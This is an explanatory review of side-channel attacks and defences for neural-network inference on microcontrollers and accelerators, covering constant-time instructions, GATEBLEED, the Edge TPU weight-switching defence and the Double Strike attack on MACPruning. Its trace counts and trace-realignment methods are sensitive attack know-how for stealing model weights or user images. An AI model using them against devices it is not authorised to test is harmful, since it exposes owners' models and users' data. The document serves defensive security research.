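Even integer instructions can take different amounts of time depending on their data. On Ibex, a multiplication by zero or one normally finishes early, so a trace can show which pixels are blank even if the program never checks for zeros. Software can set a control bit that removes this shortcut and a similar one for division by zero, and makes branches last equally long whether or not the processor takes them. The setting does not remove delays from the instruction cache or from data that straddles two memory words.

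Software for many different chips needs a guarantee about instruction timing from their manufacturers. RISC-V has had one, called Zkt, since November 2021, according to PQShield (2022). It is essentially a list of instructions that must take the same time for all operands on any chip sold as compliant. RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024) leaves out loads, stores and conditional branches. A program that looks up sigmoid values in a table therefore has no guarantee, because the address it loads from depends on the neuron's sum. Arm has a comparable processor setting called Data Independent Timing (DIT), but the Cortex-M4 predates it.

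Zkt was written for ciphers, which use integers. *Manifest for RISC-V Constant Time Floating-Point Operations* points out that neither Zkt nor its counterpart for vector instructions covers floating-point operations. A Zkt-compliant chip would therefore not guarantee the timing of Tyvodar and colleagues' formula unless a developer rewrote it in fixed point.

The time an instruction takes can also depend on what the chip did earlier. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors, which powers down in stages when idle. The same multiplication instruction took about 50, 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles, depending on how long the unit had been idle. Operand values did not affect the delay, so it reveals only whether a program has used the unit.

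That is still a leak for networks that choose their computations according to the input. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each input to only some of its subnetworks, and the attack identified the chosen one with 100% accuracy. A network that runs the same matrix multiplications for every input should not leak data this way. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider the most practical fix to be switching the unit off whenever the processor changes to another program, which increases power consumption by 2% to 12%. They also cite an attack called Thor, which showed that the time does depend on how many operands are zero when the unit is in its lowest power state.

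### Skipping zeros

Skipping multiplications by zero to save energy conflicts with constant-time execution. If four-fifths of an image's pixels are blank, a program that skips them performs 157 multiplications for a neuron with 784 inputs, while a constant-time program performs all 784.

The leak extends beyond the input image to the network's intermediate values. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so if the next layer skips zeros, its timing shows which sums were negative. A constant-time ReLU is then of little use, because the attacker can learn the signs from the next layer's timing.

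Skipping weights that are zero in the trained model is safer because their positions are the same for every input, so the running time does not depend on the user's data. A trace may still show where the zero weights are. If a model instead drops weights at random on each run, branching around the dropped weights exposes the random choice.

### Power leakage and masked code

Constant-time code can make power leakage worse. The bit mask in ReLU is all ones for a positive sum and all zeros for a negative one, which is the largest possible difference in Hamming weight. Maji and colleagues compared the power consumption of their constant-time ReLU for positive and negative sums, and the t-score passed 4.5 after about 25 measurements. An attacker who can no longer do the sweep with timing could therefore do it with a power probe. A binary search for the sign change among 256 input values takes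 eight steps, so recovering a weight might take a few hundred traces.

The multiplications also leak through power consumption. Maji and colleagues used correlation power analysis (CPA) on their constant-time multiplication on the ATmega to recover a weight's sign from the top byte of the product and the weight's size from the bottom byte. According to its documentation, Ibex's timing mode should also make power consumption independent of the data, but the changes listed there affect only timing.

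Masking removes this power leakage to first order, but it does not make a program constant-time. If a program splits a secret bit into two Boolean shares and takes one extra cycle for each share that is 1, it takes one extra cycle when the secret is 1 and either zero or two when the secret is 0, so its execution time reveals the secret.

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Extra cycles |
|---|---|---|
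| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 |

A single run reveals the bit, because one extra cycle always means 1, and none or two always means 0. A t-test on the running times would miss this leak, because the average is one extra cycle for either value of the bit. Running time combines the leakage of both shares, much as a second-order power attack does, but a cycle count on a small microcontroller contains almost no noise to hinder the attacker. Masked software on Ibex would therefore need the timing mode too, since a multiplication that finishes early reveals that a share is 0 or 1.

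## Changing the model to protect unmodified hardware

Masking, shuffling and constant-time code require control over the circuit or the instructions it runs. A company that builds a product around Google's Edge TPU controls neither. Google's compiler turns a finished model into a fixed schedule of operations, and both the compiler and the chip's design are secret. The company controls only the model, so Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, build the protection into it. They train several interchangeable versions of each layer's weights and pick among them at random for each inference.

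### Training interchangeable versions

Training starts from random weights, so training the same network twice gives different weights that work about equally well. A device could store several trained networks and switch between them, but with three networks, each set of weights would be used in a third of all runs. Choosing separately among three versions of each layer gives 27 different networks if the network has three layers.

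In a talk published as EDGE AI POD's *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, Dubey explained that mixing layers from separately trained networks lowered accuracy, because each layer had adapted to its own neighbours. The training therefore has to mix the versions as well:

1. The developer creates V versions of every layer.
2. For each small batch of training examples, the program picks one version of each layer at random and runs the batch through that combination.
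3. It calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are, and adds a penalty for versions of the same layer that resemble each other.
4. It adjusts the chosen versions to reduce the loss and leaves the others unchanged.

Over many batches, every version learns to work with every version of the neighbouring layers.

The penalty uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of weights. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The published algorithm combines the two terms like this, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

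total loss = task loss − λ × similarity

The similarity term in the printed algorithm has the wrong sign. Training minimises the total loss, so subtracting the similarity favours versions that are alike. With λ = 0.3, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 would reduce the loss by 0.27, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 by only 0.03. Elsewhere, Kurian and colleagues describe the term as penalising similarity, which requires a plus sign. The error may be only in the write-up, but a developer who followed the printed algorithm would train the versions to be more alike.

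### Selecting a version without a branch

The Edge TPU cannot run if statements, and its compiler rejected the ones that Kurian and colleagues tried. Their earlier design used ReLU to choose between two versions, X and Y. It set r randomly to +1 or −1 and computed ReLU(r)·X + ReLU(−r)·Y, which equals X when r is +1 and Y when r is −1. The revised design uses a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, which works for any number of versions. For versions X, Y and Z, the vector [0, 1, 0] gives 0·X + 1·Y + 0·Z, which is Y.

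Convolutional layers work differently because the compiler accepts only constant kernels, so the chip cannot select one during inference. Instead, it computes the convolution with every version of the kernel, in random order, and multiplies the outputs by the one-hot vector, which sets all but one of them to zero.

Model size and inference time grow linearly with the number of versions. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs stores 158,800 weights instead of 79,400 if each layer has two versions. A developer can limit the growth by protecting only some layers. Early convolutional layers usually hold few weights but process large images, so protecting them adds little to model size but much more to inference time.

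Computing every version also weakens the protection. In a convolutional layer, all the versions process the image in every run and only their order changes, which amounts to shuffling with V positions. By the rule for summed time slots, an attacker who adds up the measurements at those positions would need only about V times as many traces as without the defence.

### Why switching lowers the t-score

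Switching versions increases the spread of the readings but leaves the difference between the two averages roughly the same, so the t-score falls. Suppose an unprotected layer leaks 4 units for the fixed input and 3.5 on average for random inputs. Measurement noise has a variance of 1, and the changing inputs add a variance of 2 to the random set. With 10,000 traces in each set, the score is

0.5 / √(1/10,000 + 3/10,000) = 25

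Now let the layer alternate between two versions that leak 6 and 2 units for the fixed input. The average is still 4, but every reading is 2 units above or below it, which adds a variance of (6 − 2)²/4 = 4. If the random set stays the same, the score falls to

0.5 / √(5/10,000 + 3/10,000) = 17.7

For V versions whose weights are at least a distance d apart, Kurian and colleagues derive this bound:

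t ≤ K / √(A · d² · (V − 1)/V + B)

K is the difference between the averages, B covers measurement noise and the variation in the random inputs, and A measures how strongly the distance between versions affects the leakage. The fraction (V − 1)/V is one half for two versions and approaches 1 as V grows. Going beyond two versions at the same distance can therefore reduce the score by a factor of at most √2 (about 1.4), whereas doubling the distance can halve it.

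The derivation gives an upper bound on the variance that a given distance can add, but no lower bound, so the distance does not guarantee any added variance. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have versions with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3). If both inputs are 1, the sum is 4 with either version, so switching between them adds no variance to the leakage of the sum. An attacker who chooses the inputs could look for such cases.

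A designer can estimate the ratio of A to B by measuring the unprotected network and a configuration with two versions, then use it to predict the scores of other configurations. For the larger layer of a digit recogniser with three to eight versions, the predictions differed from the measured scores by 7 on average. That is accurate enough to compare designs, but not to predict whether a design's score will stay below 4.5.

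### Leakage and accuracy on the Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions from a Coral development board. The table gives the highest t-scores for two networks, each tested with 20,000 traces split between fixed and random inputs. The small network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and has two versions of every layer with weights. EfficientNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, has three versions of its first two layers only. The last column is calculated from the fact that t-scores grow with the square root of the number of traces.

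| Network and layer | Score without protection | Score with protection | Traces needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, convolution 1 | 207 | 186 | 1.2 times as many |
| Small network, convolution 2 | 542 | 280 | 3.7 times |
| Small network, convolution 3 | 461 | 184 | 6.3 times |
| Small network, convolution 4 | 318 | 178 | 3.2 times |
| Small network, fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185 times |
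| EfficientNet, convolution 1 | 511 | 146 | 12 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 2 | 285 | 146 | 3.8 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 3 | 316 | 73 | 19 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 4 | 313 | 73 | 18 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 5 | 285 | 132 | 4.7 times |

Every layer still fails the test by a wide margin. With a score of 146 for 20,000 traces, about 20 traces would cross the threshold. The fully connected layers improve far more than the convolutions, which is consistent with the difference in how the chip selects their weights. Kurian and colleagues report that a high-diversity configuration brought the score below 4.5 for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than 1%.

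Their earlier design, which had no diversity penalty, lowered the score of a single-layer digit recogniser from about 140 or 150 to about 70. Accuracy fell by 0.46 percentage points on that network, and by 1.46 and 1.38 points on two deeper ones. They attribute the drop in accuracy to splitting the training data among the versions and suggest training for longer.

The t-scores are also only an indirect measure of how well the weights are protected, because the test detects anything that depends on the image. In the small network's first layer, the score barely changes, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage of the input. In EfficientNet, the score falls by up to 77% in layers that have only one version, even though their weights are the same in every run, because switching in earlier layers varies their inputs.

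### More traces, and attacks on each version

In the numerical example, doubling the number of traces raises the score from 17.7 back to 25. The same holds for the general bound, because A and B shrink in proportion to the number of traces while K stays constant. Switching therefore delays detection but does not prevent it. Dubey acknowledged in the EDGE AI POD talk that leakage from the earlier design remained above the threshold, and presented the defence as an improvement for devices where nothing else can be changed.

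An attacker who wants the weights can deal with the versions in two ways. One is to recover their average. A layer with the average weights might work, since training makes the versions interchangeable. However, the derivation that the average leakage is close to the leakage of such a layer assumes that leakage changes smoothly with the weights, which is not true in a digital circuit. For an input of 37, the weights 3 and 5 give products with six and five ones in binary, an average of 5.5, while the average weight, 4, gives a product with only three.

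Recovering each version separately is probably more practical. In a fully connected layer, each version is active in one out of V runs. If the versions are unrelated, CPA needs about V² times as many traces, as with shuffling over V positions. This is consistent with the quadratic improvement Kurian and colleagues claim for a linear increase in size and time, but three versions give only a factor of nine.

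If the attacker can tell which version is active, even that factor shrinks. In the example, the two versions leak 6 and 2 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so sorting the traces at the midpoint would put about 98% of them in the right group. The gap between the two leakage levels lowers the t-score, but it also makes the versions easier to tell apart. The selection step may also help the attacker, because multiplying thousands of weights by zero probably draws less power than multiplying them by one.

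The number of combinations overstates the protection, because an attacker can recover the network one layer at a time. The attacker needs only one version of each layer, since training ensures that all combinations work. Deeper layers are harder to attack because their inputs depend on which versions ran before. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces needed for a working copy grew exponentially with the number of layers, and even a little noise could multiply it by a hundred. Switching might therefore protect a deep network better than the first-layer figures imply. Kurian and colleagues evaluated the defence with t-tests rather than by trying to recover weights, so the real increase in effort is unknown.

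The defence also leaves the user's data exposed, because the image enters the chip in the same form whichever weights process it. Pankner and colleagues reconstructed images from an Edge TPU by combining a profiled attack with a neural network that generates images. Nobody has tested whether switching weights makes such an attack harder.

### MACPruning skips part of the input

On a microcontroller, the developer controls the program as well as the model. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) has the program switch off a random set of pixels before each inference and skip the MAC operations that use them. Image classifiers often recognise a picture even with many pixels missing. Some traces then lack the operation under attack. In the others, it comes earlier by a varying amount, and the running sum contains a varying set of products. *MACPruning* protects only the first layer,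 because an attacker needs that layer's outputs to attack the next one.

Suppose each pixel stays on with probability ½. To attack the fifth product with a single prediction, the attacker has to assume one particular pattern for the first five pixels, which occurs in one run out of 32. The number of traces rises by the square of that, a factor of 1,024. For the j-th product and a probability p, the factor is

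R = 1 / (p² · max(p, 1 − p)^(2(j − 1)))

Ding and colleagues consider a defence successful if it multiplies the number of traces an attack needs by 1,000, for example from 1,000 to a million. They measured how much the signal from known weights weakened on a Cortex-M4, and the results matched the formula.

Ding and colleagues also calculated a bound for a stronger attacker, who combines all the patterns that put the target operation at the same moment. With p = ½, the factor then reaches 1,000 only at the 160th weight. Under this bound, it grows roughly in proportion to j, not exponentially, and would be about 5,400 for the last of the 864 weights in the first layer of MobileNetV2, a network designed for small devices. They consider this sufficient because they estimate that an attacker needs about 70% of the layer's weights to reproduce its function, and only 18.6% would fall below the factor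 of 1,000. They also regard the attack as theoretical, because combining the patterns would be difficult.

Switching off pixels at random works well for handwritten digits but less well for photographs. Ding and colleagues therefore train a map of the most important pixels, which always stay on. In their main configuration, 40% of the pixels are treated as important and half of the rest are on in each run, so 70% are on. The table compares this with switching off any 30% at random, for three networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy losses are relative to the original accuracy.

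| Network | Accuracy loss, all pixels random | Extra time | Accuracy loss, important pixels kept | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.48% | 0.27% | 1.72% | 0.61% |
| DenseNet121 | 5.71% | 0.26% | 2.74% | 0.58% |
| GoogleNet | 3.78% | 1.01% | 2.87% | 2.23% |

The extra time is small because the first layer accounts for little of the work in these networks. The checks raise the time per pixel in that layer from 6 cycles to an average of up to 17.5, according to Ding and colleagues' cycle counts. But in the 784-512-10 digit recogniser, where the first layer holds 99% of the weights, inference could take nearly three times as long.

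### What the skipping reveals

The program decides for each pixel whether it is important and, if not, whether to skip it. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) showed that these decisions are visible in the trace, because important pixels, less important pixels that stay on and skipped pixels each lead to a different sequence of instructions, with a different length and shape. Constant-time code avoids this kind of leak. An attacker who can read the decisions knows which products went into each sum and can realign the traces. The bounds that Ding and colleagues calculated assume that the attacker cannot tell which pixels were skipped in a given trace, so they do not cover this case.

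Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description and ran it on a Cortex-M4. The test network was tiny, with 32 inputs and five neurons in its first layer. They attacked seven weights in each of these neurons, for a total of 25 important weights and 10 less important ones, using up to 50,000 traces.

| Program and attack | Weights recovered |
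|---|---|
| Unprotected, ordinary CPA | 34 of all 35 |
| MACPruning, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 important |
| MACPruning, using the visible decisions | 24 of 25 important, all 10 less important |

The improved attack missed only one important weight, the same one that the attack on the unprotected program missed, so MACPruning was probably not what protected it. These rates somewhat favour the attacker, because Casalino and colleagues assumed when attacking each weight that they already knew all the earlier weights in the neuron.

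The researchers had not expected to recover the less important weights, but the processor leaked each one again during the next multiplication, which in this test always belonged to an important pixel. Each additional less important pixel in between would double the number of traces needed, so the 100% recovery rate would not hold for a whole image.

Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the branches would not hide which pixels are important, though they did not measure a program without branches. The program they describe calculates the address of a routine that either multiplies or does nothing, so important pixels look the same in a trace as other active pixels. But the program still skips the multiplication for some pixels, and never for an important one. A less important pixel that is on half the time has only about a one in a million chance of being on in 20 runs in a row, so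 the map of important pixels would soon become visible. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from the rule that important pixels always stay on, and that it affects any type of network that uses MACPruning.

The program could instead multiply for every pixel and discard the unwanted products with a bit mask. This would hide the decisions from a timing attack, but the operations would then happen at fixed times, and only the contents of the running sum would vary. An attacker could remove that variation by setting the less important pixels to zero. Dropping the special treatment of important pixels would hide the map, but it would roughly double the loss of accuracy on MobileNetV2 and leave the skipped operations visible. Casalino and colleagues leave a safer design to future work.
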